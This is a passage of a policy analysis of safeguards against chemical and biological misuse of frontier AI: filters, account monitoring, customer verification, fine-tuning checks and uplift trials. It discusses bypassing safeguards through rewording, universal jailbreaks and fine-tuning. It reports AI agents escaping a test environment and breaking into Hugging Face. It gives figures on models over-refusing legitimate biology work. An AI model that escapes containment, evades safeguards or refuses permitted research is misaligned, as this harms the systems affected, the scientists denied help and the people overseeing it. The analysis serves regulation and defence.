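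Account monitoring looks for patterns over time. At OpenAI, an account that crosses a risk threshold gets deeper automated review and sometimes human review. The company can then tighten the filters, suspend the account or ban it. This catches users whose requests look harmless individually but suspicious together. The drawback is that the company examines customers' conversations, including those of honest researchers with unusual interests, and OpenAI calls account enforcement a coarse tool. It is even coarser for API customers, because one account may serve thousands of people. OpenAI lets these customers attach an identifier to each end user, so it can act against one person without cutting off everyone else.

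Account monitoring also limits how often a user can try again. CADE's *OpenAI deploys new safeguards for AI models to curb biothreat risks* reports that a monitor for two earlier models, o3 and o4-mini, blocked 98.7% of risky prompts in simulated tests. The tests did not account for users who reworded a blocked request. If each rewording independently had a 1.3% chance of success, a user would have about a 50% chance of getting through within 53 attempts. Suspending the account after ten attempts would reduce that to about 12%. Real attempts are not independent, and a suspended user can open a new account, but the calculation shows why a filter's block rate is a poor measure of protection without the rules for repeated attempts.

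### A named technique, a measured result or a justification

The simplest law would require every frontier developer to use listed techniques, such as refusal training and screening of requests and answers. An inspector could check this largely from documents, which is an advantage if every state has to enforce the duty and many have few AI specialists.

A developer could comply with such a law while providing very little protection. The Frontier Model Forum counts keyword detection as one of the simpler kinds of automated monitoring, so a short list of banned words might qualify. A developer could also install a good classifier but set its threshold so high that it almost never blocks anything. Or it could train a model to refuse and then sell a fine-tuning service that lets customers undo the training.

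A company that builds a product on another developer's model could comply with a filter requirement by adding a filter that provides no benefit. Mahato (2026), in *Safeguard-Conditioned Uplift*, tested biology assistants that combined a commercial model with an added filter. Two of six combinations met his standard for being selective without blocking too many ordinary questions. Both met it because of refusals by the provider of Claude Opus, which occurred before the added filter ran. The added filter lowered the selectivity score by 4.3 points in one combination and did not change it in the other.

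A law could instead require a result, such as safeguards that stop 99% of a set of dangerous requests. The developer could choose any method that met the target, though a list of banned words would probably fail. But a developer that knew the test could train its model to refuse those questions and little else. If the test included only dangerous requests, a model that refused all biology questions would get a perfect score. And if the test allowed only one attempt per question, like the one behind the 98.7% figure, the developer could pass with a filter that a patient user would eventually get past.

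OpenAI already uses two methods that would make such a test harder to game. Half the prompts in its fixed jailbreak set come from an attacking model that the company did not use to produce training data, so Astra could not simply have learned that attacker's habits. In another test, the attacker has a set number of attempts and can adjust its approach after each reply, and the defence succeeds only if every attempt fails.

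It is harder to confirm what a "safe" answer contains. A model may begin with a warning and then supply most of the dangerous information, or remove one detail and leave the rest. Mahato tested three families of AI models as automatic checkers, using 7,200 judgements, and none met the reliability standards he had set in advance. Until better checkers exist, a law based on refusal rates would rely partly on how answers look, and specialists would have to read at least a sample of them.

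The third option is to make developers justify their safeguards. Each would have to explain who might misuse the model and how, which safeguards it has chosen, and why they are enough. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* already follows this approach internally. In it, OpenAI says that it does not deploy a model with "High" capability until the associated risks are "sufficiently minimized", and that a group of its own leaders recommends which safeguards that requires. This kind of duty can cover safeguards that are hard to score, such as account monitoring, and it does not go out of date when a better filter appears.

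It also gives a developer the most room to justify weak safeguards. A company could describe the likely attacker as a beginner who sends single questions, show convincingly that its model resists that person, and leave out skilled groups or agents connected to biological software. The document would be accurate, but those groups could still easily misuse the model. If the company also decides what counts as sufficient, the duty adds little to a voluntary framework.

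A duty to justify therefore needs a regulator that can reject the justification. SecureBio's *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment* reports that when Anthropic released Claude Fable to the public, government officials feared that users could get around the safeguards. The officials had no established procedure to follow, so they had to improvise and pass on their concerns informally. Many states would be in a weaker position, with no frontier developer on their territory and nobody qualified to assess one.

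A law that required both a measured result and a justification would be harder to satisfy without effective safeguards than a law that required only one. A regulator with few specialists could compare results between companies, and developers would have to explain in the justification which attackers and uses the test left out. States that cannot yet run either process could require developers to use a set list of techniques as a temporary minimum, but a state that required nothing more would have little assurance that its developers' safeguards worked.

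### GovAI's proposal for comparable evidence

Both a result and a justification depend on evidence that regulators can compare, and developers currently report their safeguards in different ways. The Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation known as GovAI, addressed this in June 2026. GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* makes seven recommendations:

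1. Report results on shared benchmarks, with separate figures for each category of biological risk and for harmless prompts that the safeguards wrongly block.
2. Report in a standard form how easily users can bypass the safeguards and how well the model performs once they have.
3. Report whether the safeguards are adequate for each major way of deploying the model, because one model may have different safeguards on different platforms and access tiers.
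4. Specify how the required safeguards become stronger as biological uplift increases within a single capability tier.
5. Report how the developer reassesses and updates its safeguards when new findings emerge.
6. Introduce trusted access programmes for vetted researchers as models become more scientifically capable.
7. Add other oversight wherever such a programme relaxes the restrictions on the model.

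Several of these recommendations would prevent the forms of paper compliance described above. A developer that refused all biology questions would have to report that it refused many harmless prompts. Separate figures for each category would expose a company that protected only the topics in the best-known tests. This matters because Timm and colleagues found that the strength of safeguards varies by field as well as by company. The second recommendation would show whether a jailbroken model is still a capable assistant or is badly weakened. Anthropic's tests with Claude Opus 4 suggest that this difference can be large.

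The third recommendation would stop a developer from testing its most restricted version and selling a looser one. OpenAI, for example, has trained Astra to refuse more requests from users the company has flagged as high risk, and it gives vetted organisations more permissive access. A single score for "Astra" could come from testing it under any of these settings.

Fourth, a law could require stronger safeguards in proportion to a model's measured uplift. Safety frameworks usually attach a set of safeguards to a capability threshold. If safeguards change only at a threshold, a model just short of Anthropic's CB-2 threshold for novel weapons needs no more protection than one that has barely reached CB-1. However, the trials that measure uplift in people are slow and have so far given wide margins of error.

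GovAI presents the recommendations as a start. It points out that current evaluations concentrate on the model and largely miss access controls and monitoring after release, so it sketches composite "safeguard levels" that would combine results from all the layers and show which kinds of attacker a deployment can withstand. A rule could require one of these levels, which would be simpler than listing a score for every layer. But a composite can let a strong result in one layer hide a weak one in another, so the rule would also need a minimum for each layer. The report has not gone through formal peer review, and regulators could not enforce its levels until someone had fully defined them.

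### An invented example of error rates

Any measured result for a filter involves two kinds of error, missing malicious requests and wrongly flagging legitimate ones. Wrongful flags are easy to underestimate when almost all users are legitimate. The following example uses invented numbers.

Suppose a developer receives 10 million biology requests a day, ten of them malicious. Its classifier catches 99% of malicious requests and wrongly flags 0.5% of legitimate ones. On average, it misses one malicious request every ten days and flags about 50,000 legitimate requests a day. Only about one in 5,000 flagged requests is malicious, even though the classifier is right more than 99% of the time.

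The developer could have people review the flags before blocking anything. At five minutes each, 50,000 reviews a day would take more than 4,000 hours, which would require about 520 people working eight-hour shifts. Most developers will therefore let software decide, either by blocking every flagged request or by sending it to a second classifier, as Anthropic and OpenAI do.

Suppose the law requires the classifier to catch 99.9% of malicious requests. The developer can comply by lowering the classifier's threshold for flagging requests. If that raises the share of legitimate requests wrongly flagged to 2%, the classifier will stop roughly one more malicious request every eleven days and flag 150,000 more legitimate ones every day. Whether this is worthwhile depends on what the extra malicious request would have led to. Stopping it may matter little if it was one of a long series, but could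 matter enormously if it would have supplied the missing step in a nearly complete weapon.

A legal limit on wrong flags can let more malicious requests through. If no more than 0.05% of legitimate requests may be flagged, wrong flags fall to about 5,000 a day, but the developer may have to raise the threshold until the classifier catches only 90% of malicious requests and misses one a day. A law that limited only one kind of error would encourage developers to allow more of the other, while limiting both would force them to build a better classifier. That is possible up to a point but may be beyond a smaller company.

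The limit on wrongly flagged requests is also easier for a regulator to check than the limit on misses. Specialists can read a sample of flagged requests and count the mistakes. They cannot count misses this way, because nothing separates the malicious requests that went unflagged from the harmless ones. The regulator therefore has to measure the catch rate with a test written by experts, and a high required rate needs a large test. To show with 95% confidence that it misses no more than 0.1% of malicious requests, a classifier would have to catch every one of about 3,000 test requests. The most dangerous group of questions in SecureBio's BioTIER benchmark has 249, and a classifier that caught them all could still miss about 1.2% of malicious requests at the same confidence level.

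An average catch rate is also a poor guide to the worst case. The 99% in the example applies only to requests like those in the test. An attacker with a universal jailbreak gets most requests through but barely affects the average. OpenAI thinks a universal jailbreak probably exists for any model of the current type, and aims to make finding one take considerable time and effort. A law could adopt the same aim by requiring that a skilled team fail to find one within a stated number of hours and attempts.

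A limit on wrong flags that is meant to protect scientists would have to be measured as a share of scientific requests, not of all traffic. If the 10 million biology requests were part of a billion requests of every kind, the 50,000 wrong flags would be only 0.005% of the total. Under a limit of 0.05% of all traffic, a developer could flag one legitimate biology request in twenty and still comply. Anthropic's figure of 0.05% is a share of all traffic, so it does not show how often the system stops a biologist. Cunningham and colleagues mention that their probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did.

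### The cost to legitimate users

SecureBio notes that the great majority of AI use in biology is legitimate, by students as well as researchers. Public measurements of how often safeguards stop these users differ widely. Mahato tested models on one set of legitimate biology questions and found that the provider's safeguards refused 33.1% of them for Claude Opus 4.8 and 32.0% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, but none for Gemini 3.5 or o4-mini. On BioTIER, almost every model answered almost every harmless question.

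The choice of questions probably explains much of the difference. Mahato's figures come from a benchmark for studying excessive refusal in biology, and such questions tend to be close to dangerous topics. The one-third refusal rate is therefore not an estimate of how often Claude refuses a typical biologist. It does suggest that people who work near dangerous topics, including those who develop vaccines and treatments, are affected much more than an average implies. *BioSecBench-Refusal* also found significant refusal rates on routine tasks. It found that rates differed widely between providers, and concluded from this that there is no consensus on how much research value to give up for safety. A legal minimum would have to decide this for everyone, or leave each state to decide it differently.

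One argument against safeguards is that those meant to stop attackers can also make models less useful to the victims of an attack. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The Indian Express reports that Hugging Face's co-founder Clément Delangue told the Security Council in September that the company had used a Chinese model to help defend itself because it had fewer restrictions than comparable American ones.

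The case concerned cybersecurity, so a duty limited to CBRN weapons would not have changed what Hugging Face could ask. But a similar problem could arise in biology. A public health laboratory facing an unfamiliar outbreak might need help with a respiratory virus that OpenAI's filters block for ordinary users. Hugging Face could turn to a less restricted model. If every state imposed the duty and enforced it well, the laboratory might have no such model, so over-refusal would do more harm than it does now.

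Developers reply that they can give vetted users wider access without loosening safeguards for everyone. The best figures come from cybersecurity, where OpenAI offers approved defenders a less restricted service called Daybreak Blue. Defenders use working demonstrations of security flaws to decide what to repair first. On tasks that involved building one, Astra completed 2.4% with its standard safeguards and 92% with Daybreak Blue. On a separate set of advanced requests, many beyond what Daybreak Blue is meant to allow, it fully completed only 3.5%. These are the company's own tests, but they suggest that a developer can remove most of the burden from a known group while keeping some restrictions.

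OpenAI has a similar programme for biology, with stronger checks on the institution and its intended use, but it is open to organisations and the company has published no comparable completion rates. A student, an independent researcher or a small laboratory in a country where the company does little business could still face the standard filters. Approval also takes time, which the victim of an attack or an outbreak may not have. Wider access therefore works better for users whom a developer already knows than for those who first need help in an emergency.

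A law could set different limits for different services. *BioSecBench-Refusal* argues that an assistant open to anyone should not have to meet the same standard as a controlled platform for verified life scientists. The open assistant could refuse more dual-use requests, while the controlled platform would have to keep wrong refusals low and monitor its users more closely, in line with GovAI's last recommendation. If the law required filters but let each company decide whether to offer wider access, a developer could comply most cheaply by refusing anything doubtful, and scientists would lose help with legitimate work.

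## How would customer verification work for API and fine-tuning access?

To give virologists more help than the public, a developer must be able to tell who the virologists are. Filters cannot do this because a vaccine researcher and an attacker may type the same question. Customer verification provides the missing context in seven steps, from identifying the customer to withdrawing access. A determined person can get past any one step, so the protection depends on having to get past all seven.

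### From application to withdrawal

The developer first establishes that the customer exists and is who it claims to be. Under OpenAI's *API Organization Verification*, a business may have to give its legal name, address and registration number and support them with official documents. An individual needs an original government ID and sometimes a selfie, and can verify only one account or organisation. This stops people who invent a name and makes it harder for a banned user to return. It may not stop someone who uses stolen documents or gets an acquaintance to pass the check for them. It also does not show what people who apply under their own names intend to do.

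If the customer is a company, the developer next has to find out who owns or controls it. A genuine registration certificate may belong to a shell company run by someone the developer would have refused. Owners can also hide behind people who hold shares in name only, or behind a chain of companies in several countries. Developers cannot easily trace them unless governments keep reliable ownership registers. OpenAI checks business records and carries out "compliance or risk screening", but its published requirements do not mention owners.

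The developer then checks the customer and its owners against sanctions and exclusion lists. The Security Council's sanctions lists already apply in every state, and governments add other names. This check identifies known networks, but a first-time attacker will not be on any list.

Rules that exclude whole groups are harder to apply. ERP Today's *Anthropic’s Ban Lift and Claude Science Launch Test the New Rules* reports that on 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department told Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic shut out every user because it could not reliably verify nationality in real time. Other governments could cause the same result by ordering exclusions that developers lack the data to apply.

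The developer assesses purpose by asking what the customer wants to do and whether that fits the customer's type of organisation. OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* requires a biology research purpose consistent with the applicant's institutional mission. This test would exclude a marketing firm that wanted help growing viruses, but not a real virologist with bad intentions. According to The Next Web's *‘Access versus catastrophe’*, Anthropic says bad actors present dangerous requests as ordinary research.

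A successful applicant should get only the access that its purpose requires. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research* describes two tiers of access to GPT-Rosalind, the company's specialised biology model. The Discovery tier covers everyday work such as reviewing literature and planning experiments. The Research tier covers frontier biology, and Discovery customers must pass a further review to reach it. Tiers limit the damage from a mistaken approval, but they fail if an approved user shares a login or resells access.

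Monitoring compares what customers do with what they said they would do. It gives the developer its best chance of catching a stolen account, or an employee who starts a private project after the employer has won approval. Tom's Guide's *Anthropic says it blocked researchers using Claude for possible bioweapon research* reports that Anthropic blocked researchers who had concealed their location and the purpose of their work. They had got past the geographic restrictions, but Anthropic detected them through their behaviour. Anthropic also found requests coming through a platform that served many life scientists, some with military ties. The account comes from Anthropic, and the link to weapons was only a possibility.

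Finally, the developer withdraws access from a customer that has lied, changed its purpose or misused the model. OpenAI reserves the right to suspend biology customers at its sole discretion, and requires them to report suspected misuse or unauthorised access within 24 hours. Withdrawing access does not remove answers the customer already has. It also depends on the first step, because a ban has little effect if the customer can open another account.

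### Why fine-tuning needs stricter checks

Fine-tuning can weaken a model's refusals, even by accident, and this affects everyone who later uses that version, whereas an ordinary jailbreak affects only the conversations in which someone uses it.

The customer's data may also be dangerous in itself. A laboratory's unpublished results on a pathogen could teach a model things its developer removed from the original training data or never had. A general-purpose filter might classify each record as routine science.

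The developer therefore has to check the data and the finished model as well as the customer. Microsoft has described automatic checks on both the data and the model for fine-tuning on Azure, its cloud service. The job fails if the training data contains harmful content above a set severity. After training, Microsoft tests the model for harmful answers before the customer can deploy it. The harm types in its sample error message are hate, self-harm and violence. A file of virus sequences would probably trigger none of these, so a rule on CBRN weapons would have to require tests specific to those weapons and specialists who can interpret what the tests flag.

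If the fine-tuned model stays on the developer's servers, the developer can keep its classifiers running, because the customer's training does not alter them.

OpenAI is closing its self-service fine-tuning. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations*, organisations that had never used it lost the option on 7 May 2026, and active customers will be unable to start new jobs from 6 January 2027. Existing fine-tuned models will remain available until OpenAI retires their base models, so a law that covered only new fine-tuning jobs would miss them.

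### What developers require in 2026

Developers still require little information from ordinary API customers. Anthropic tells scientists that they can use Claude through its API as soon as they create an account. It has begun to ask for ID in a few situations, including access to certain capabilities. According to Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude*, users need a physical photo ID and may have to take a live selfie, and the check usually takes under five minutes.

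OpenAI requires verification for certain models and features, but an organisation that fails can keep the access it already had. An analyst quoted in IT Brew's *OpenAI's API verification for orgs a first step, say analysts* (2025) notes that OpenAI verifies the organisation, not each user.

Google is harder to compare. IT Brew mentions Google's administrator controls for the Gemini app, but these help an organisation manage its own staff. Google does not use them to check who those people are or what they want.

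OpenAI and Anthropic vet customers more closely for advanced biology. OpenAI's Life Science Research Special Access Program gives selected institutions more detailed answers in dual-use areas while still blocking help with weapons. OpenAI's Trusted Access programme serves vetted organisations that want to use its mainline models for biology.

GPT-Rosalind relies on vetting even more heavily. According to OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-5.5 System Card* (2026), the model is trained not to refuse sophisticated biology questions, although it should still refuse malicious requests that would help someone make a weapon. No automated monitor blocks its answers in real time, and OpenAI calls trusted access the primary safeguard. Applicants must have a legitimate mission, a credible use, proper oversight of their research and the ability to control who uses the model. The person who applies must also pass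 a government ID check, according to OpenAI's *Request access*. The programme began with American customers. It opened to eligible organisations worldwide in September, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026).

An impostor who passed OpenAI's vetting for GPT-Rosalind-5.5 would gain a more permissive model, but not a far more capable one. On questions about errors in laboratory protocols that are not available online, GPT-Rosalind-5.5 scored 53.3%, against 44.1% for the general-purpose GPT-5.5. On virology troubleshooting it scored slightly lower, 51.2% against 53.7%. OpenAI reports these scores but gives no figures for the vetting, such as how many applicants it refused or how many approved customers it later cut off. A regulator would need such figures to judge whether vetting, the primary safeguard, works.

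Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* states that anyone can use Claude Fable 5.1, while Claude Mythos 5.1, the same model with safeguards designed for cybersecurity and life sciences work, is available only through trusted access. Anthropic's *Expanding support for scientists* states that the Fable models block professional biology and drug development questions. The company is setting up an access programme for life scientists with the US government and has enrolled its first participants. IntuitionLabs' *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* (2026) describes Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program as open by invitation only.

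### Banks, gene synthesis and computing providers

The phrase "know your customer" comes from banking. Banks identify their customers and the real owners of corporate customers, ask what an account is for, watch transactions and report suspicious ones to the authorities. Another analyst quoted by IT Brew compared OpenAI's check to similar rules for cryptocurrency and saw it as a way to regulate without creating a completely new system of records.

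The comparison with banks works well for the first three steps but less well for monitoring. A payment has an amount and a recipient, and the authorities can often trace or freeze the money. A dangerous answer can't be taken back once someone has read it, and the developer can't see what the reader then does in a laboratory. Money launderers also tend to move money repeatedly, so a bank can look for patterns, whereas an attacker may need only a few answers. Banks also have an established office to report to, which a developer that notices a worrying series of biology questions may not have.

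Companies that make DNA to order offer a closer comparison. They can screen the sequence a customer orders against known dangerous ones and check whether the customer has a legitimate reason to want it. *Towards Responsible Governance of Biological Design Tools* (Moulange, Alexanian and colleagues, 2023) lists 25 measures against the misuse of AI systems that help design proteins and other biological agents, and includes customer checks and DNA synthesis screening among the seven most promising. Many laboratories both buy DNA and use AI models, so one trusted verification could serve for both.

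However, a DNA company can compare the sequence in each order with a list and hold a doubtful order while someone looks into it. AI developers have no agreed list of dangerous questions, and chatbot users expect an answer within seconds. A DNA company also needs a delivery address, which chatbot users do not have to give. Moulange and colleagues warn that AI design tools may help people evade sequence screening, which would make DNA companies more dependent on their customer checks too.

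A third model comes from *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023), which proposed that the US government should make cloud companies verify customers who buy very large amounts of computing power, keep records on them and report high-risk ones. Egan and Heim point out that a cloud company can cut off a customer at any time, whereas a government cannot take back an exported chip. An AI developer can likewise cut off a customer's API access at any time.

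Their scheme also protects privacy in a way that API verification cannot. Cloud companies already measure each customer's computing use to bill for it, so they can apply a threshold without looking at what the customer is doing. A question about a pathogen may use no more computing than a question about a recipe, so an AI developer can find it only by examining the content. Egan and Heim designed their scheme to oversee the development of powerful models and excluded large-scale use of finished models.

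A computing threshold would miss many specialised biology tools even at the development stage. Moulange and colleagues calculate that training RoseTTAFold, a widely used protein-folding model, took at most 3.7 × 10²⁰ operations and would have cost about $10,000 in 2023. The reporting threshold that a US executive order set for biological models that year was 10²³ operations, roughly 270 times higher.

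### Three applicants

Suppose a frontier developer subject to a law implementing the duty has three customers: a student with a chat account, a university virology laboratory that wants to fine-tune a model on its own data, and a reseller whose app has thousands of users the developer never sees.

For a student who uses a chatbot for microbiology coursework, the law should require only an ordinary account with the standard filters switched on. This is close to OpenAI's current practice. *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests* explains that the company runs extra automatic checks on some biology requests. Checking the student's passport would confirm their name but would not make a dangerous answer any safer to give. If the student later needs help that the filters block, the university should apply for access and take responsibility for supervision.

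The virology laboratory would have to pass every step. The developer would confirm that the university exists, that the laboratory's head has authority to apply and that no undisclosed partner controls the project. It would check the lists, read a description of the research and ask for evidence that the university's biosafety committee had approved it. The laboratory would name each person who would use the model.

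The developer would then scan the laboratory's dataset with software, and a specialist would read whatever was flagged. Before giving the laboratory access, the developer would check whether the fine-tuned model answers requests the original refused or has new dangerous abilities. It would keep the model on its own servers and repeat the review if the data, the users or the purpose changed. The developer should refuse to fine-tune on a dataset that would make the model dangerous in almost anyone's hands, however reputable the laboratory is.

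Resellers are the hardest case, because the developer can fully verify the company and still know nothing about its users. OpenAI's *Safety checks* recommends, but does not require, that API customers attach a stable code to each end user's requests. If a reseller omits the codes and high-risk requests continue after a warning, usually for seven days, every user of the app may lose access to the model. The codes need not reveal users' names to the developer. Vercel's *AI Gateway Safety Identifiers* describes an intermediary service that passes them to OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta without identifying the user.

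The law should make these codes compulsory. It should also require the reseller to know which account each code belongs to, stop blocked users from signing up again, and impose the same terms on anyone who resells its service. The developer should reduce safeguards for a reseller only if each end user who benefits has passed the same checks as a direct customer. OpenAI is even stricter with GPT-Rosalind, which approved customers may use only for internal work.

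### Privacy, exclusion and cost

Verification can give an AI company access to both a customer's passport and their research questions. Anthropic reduces this risk by leaving the documents with an outside firm, Persona, and promises to use them only to confirm identity, not to train models. But a firm that holds identity documents for many companies is an attractive target for attackers. ID Tech Wire's *Anthropic Adds ID Verification for Claude Capabilities via Persona* notes that the US Government Accountability Office has raised concerns about the concentration of identity data with such vendors. In April 2026 the governor of Wisconsin vetoed an age verification bill, citing the privacy risks of collecting IDs and biometric data.

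A law could answer much of this objection by limiting how long anyone may keep the documents, requiring identity records to be kept separate from conversations, and allowing staff to connect the two only after a serious warning sign. Monitoring would still be intrusive, which is a good reason to reserve the closest monitoring for customers who agree to it in exchange for weaker safeguards.

The objection about exclusion is stronger, because current checks exclude some people for reasons unrelated to risk. OpenAI accepts ID only from supported countries and territories, while Anthropic accepts it from most countries. Both refuse digital IDs. A refugee without a valid passport could fail these checks, and so could a scientist whose government issues mainly digital IDs.

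Institutions face similar barriers. OpenAI's plan for academic laboratories is open only to those at US universities, so laboratories elsewhere need a business agreement. Scientists who could meet the requirements may still resent them. In a post on OpenAI's forum, *Censoring policies for Biology in the name of the 'Trusted Access'*, a long-standing subscriber complains that the filters block ordinary academic work. One complaint does not show how common the problem is, but a laboratory in a poorer country would have the same difficulty and fewer ways around it.

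The law should therefore require developers to accept other proof, such as confirmation from a health ministry, a university or an international scientific body. Vouching also makes fraud possible, so a body that repeatedly vouches for unsuitable people should lose the right to vouch. Developers should also have to give reasons for a refusal and hear an appeal. OpenAI currently says that nobody can manually override a verification result and that it cannot give further details about a decision. Giving reasons would also help with Kim's concern that governments may see the refusal of a customer as a judgement on that customer's country.

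Cost is a problem mainly for small customers. OpenAI asks biology applicants to confirm that they have basic controls against misuse by insiders, such as separation of duties for privileged roles, and a named person responsible for insider threats. A pharmaceutical company will already have these, but a start-up with two scientists has little scope to separate duties. The law could scale such controls to the number of users, or let a small firm work under the supervision of a university that has already passed. Small resellers could probably add user codes cheaply, since each request would need only one extra field. Checking every user's identity would cost them much more, which is another reason to require it only when they seek weaker safeguards.

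### Checking everyone or only some

A law could require developers to verify every customer, or only those who seek dangerous capabilities. Verifying everyone makes it harder for banned users to return and gives investigators a name if a dangerous request gets past the filters. It may also deter people who would misuse a model only if they felt anonymous.

Checking every user's identity would shut out many people who pose no danger. Suppose a developer has 100 million users, of whom 50,000 want advanced help with biology, and its identity check wrongly rejects 1% of honest people. Checking everyone would shut out about a million people, while checking only those who want the advanced help would shut out about 500. A first-time attacker with a valid passport would pass under either rule. Questions about purpose and supervision might expose such an attacker, but they take too much staff time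 to ask 100 million people, so a developer could realistically check only identity at that scale.

Selective checks have a different weakness, because they depend on the developer recognising when someone is seeking a dangerous capability, usually with a classifier. If the classifier misses the request, an unverified user gets the answer, so selective checks cannot compensate for a poor classifier.

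For ordinary chat and API use, selective checks are still the better choice because they focus scrutiny where a mistake would matter most. But a developer cannot judge fine-tuning or resale from single requests, so the law should require checks whenever a customer buys either service, whatever the stated purpose.

Developers would also need a common standard for what triggers a check and a lawful way to warn each other about applicants they have refused for suspected misuse. Otherwise, a refused applicant could try the next company. But one mistaken refusal could then shut a scientist out of every frontier model, so developers should share a refusal only after the applicant has had a chance to appeal.

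## What would pre-deployment testing have to show?

A developer needs to know what its model can do before it can sensibly decide which requests to filter or which customers to vet. Pre-deployment testing should show this while the developer can still change the release. Testers have to measure both how much the model, without safeguards, could help someone build a weapon and how much effort an attacker needs to get that help once safeguards are in place.

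A single test of the finished product can't show whether a model lacks dangerous knowledge or its safeguards are keeping that knowledge from users. Suppose a model with its safeguards on correctly answers 5% of a set of dangerous chemistry questions. It may know very little chemistry, or it may know enough to answer 70% of them but refuse most of the time. Only the second kind of model becomes dangerous once a working jailbreak circulates. Testers can tell which kind they have only by also running the model without safeguards.

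In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) propose a standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological capabilities. Developers following it would state which safeguards were active during each test. A developer that reports only results obtained with safeguards active can make the model look less dangerous than it will be after someone finds a jailbreak.

### Questions, red teams and trials with people

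The cheapest test is a question benchmark, a fixed set of questions with a scoring method. One example is DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions that the company Scale AI developed with the US government's testing centre. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* reports that Scale tested about 30 frontier models on it. The models generally got about half the questions right, and the best reached about 67%. Scale withheld the data because models can learn the answers to a widely published test.

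A high benchmark score shows that a model has relevant knowledge, but not that a novice could use that knowledge in a laboratory. A low score is reassuring only if the testers tried hard to get the model's best performance, since better instructions or a search tool might raise it. Even then, it doesn't cover dangerous topics that the questions leave out. Benchmarks are therefore most useful for screening: a regulator can use them to decide which models must undergo more expensive tests.

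In expert red-teaming, specialists spend days or weeks trying to get dangerous help from a model, with or without its safeguards. One success proves that the danger exists, but if they fail, the regulator learns only that these specialists did not get such help in the time they had. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) values red-teaming for such discoveries but argues that it cannot show whether a model systematically improves what non-experts can do. Showing that requires a comparison with people who don't have a model.

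A pre-release evaluation by Amazon staff and the firm Nemesys Insights made this comparison in all four CBRN fields. Most participants had a little relevant education. For chemistry, they needed at least one college course but could not have completed a degree in the subject. The researchers assigned each person a fictional attacker to play, a weapon and a target, and asked for an attack plan. In every scenario, the attacker aimed to cause at least 100 casualties.

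Some participants planned with only internet search, and others had a model from the start. A third group planned without a model on the first day and revised the plan with one on the second. Specialists graded the plans without knowing who had used a model. Comparing the groups let the researchers estimate separately how much a model helps people write a plan and how much it helps them improve one. The estimate for improvement is weaker because nobody revised a plan without a model, so part of any gain may come from the extra day.

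Gupta and colleagues found that plans written with a model sometimes earned expert-level ratings for their instructions, but they confirmed a material benefit only in the radiological field. This is useful evidence on weapons the biology trials did not cover, but it is limited to planning. The graders estimated on paper how likely each step was to succeed, and no participant had to obtain a radioactive source or handle one safely. A laboratory trial comes closer to what an attacker would have to do, but it takes much longer and can safely use only harmless substitutes.

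### When a model crosses a capability threshold

A capability threshold, such as Anthropic's CB-1 or OpenAI's "High", is the level of ability at which a developer or a law requires stronger safeguards. According to Gupta and colleagues, safety frameworks largely focus on whether a model gives non-experts expert-level instruction, whether this help is material, and whether it lets them reliably produce and deploy a weapon. Someone has to turn those terms into numbers before a test can give a clear answer. Two studies of the same model may reach different verdicts if only one admits biology graduates as "non-experts" or counts an attack with ten casualties.

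The choice of baseline is especially open to abuse. Testers may measure uplift against tools that include rival models already on sale. Suppose 6% of people succeed at a task with the internet alone, and three successive models raise this to 8%, 10% and 12%. Each model adds only two points to what was already available, but together they double the success rate. A law should therefore fix the baseline, for example at internet access without AI, so that it does not rise as new models are released.

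A finding of "no significant uplift" also provides less assurance than it seems to. It means that chance could explain the difference between the groups, which in a small trial can be true even of a large difference. Gupta and colleagues cite an early trial by the RAND Corporation, which had teams plan a biological attack with or without models from the summer of 2023. The p-value was 0.64, so a difference of that size would be common even if the models had no effect. But the trial had only 15 teams, so it could have detected only a very large effect.

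A developer should have to show that any uplift is below a stated limit. If the law required only a trial that found no significant uplift, the easiest way to pass would be to run a very small trial. McCaslin and colleagues ask developers to say which results would "rule in" or "rule out" a dangerous capability. A regulator should require them to do this before the test begins.

### How many people a trial needs

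Suppose 6% of novices complete a laboratory task with the internet alone, and a regulator wants to know whether a model doubles this to 12%. By convention, the trial should have an 80% chance of detecting the doubling if it is real (its power), and researchers call a difference significant if chance would produce one that large less than 5% of the time. The usual approximation for the number of people in each group is:

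n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two success rates, 1.96 corresponds to the 5% significance level, and 0.84 corresponds to 80% power. With rates of 0.06 and 0.12, the term in brackets is 0.0564 + 0.1056 = 0.162, and the squared difference is 0.0036. Each group therefore needs 7.84 × 0.162 ÷ 0.0036, or about 350 people, which makes about 700 in all.

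Hong and colleagues expected success rates of 19% and 40% in their laboratory trial. For those rates, the formula gives about 70 people per group, slightly fewer than they recruited. Low success rates and small differences require far more people. A trial would need about 1,200 per group to detect a rise from 6% to 9%.

Even the larger trial can't prove that a model gives no help. If 6% succeeded in both groups of 350, the 95% confidence interval for the difference would still run from a fall of 3.5 percentage points to a rise of 3.5. A regulator could reasonably accept this if it had set the limit at a rise of six points. With that limit, a model that gives no help would have an 80% chance of passing a trial with about 250 people in each group. With a limit of three points, the same chance of passing would require nearly 1,000 in each group.

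Such trials can also produce false alarms. If a law required one in each of the four CBRN fields, a model that gave no help in any of them would still show a statistically significant increase in at least one field about 10% of the time.

Trials of this size are hard to fit into a release schedule. Hong and colleagues' trial tested 153 people in eight weeks. At that pace, testing 700 would take five rounds, or about nine months, and by then the developer would probably have replaced the model. A law that gave the regulator 30 days to object could not require such a trial, and a law that made every model wait for one would delay useful releases by most of a year.

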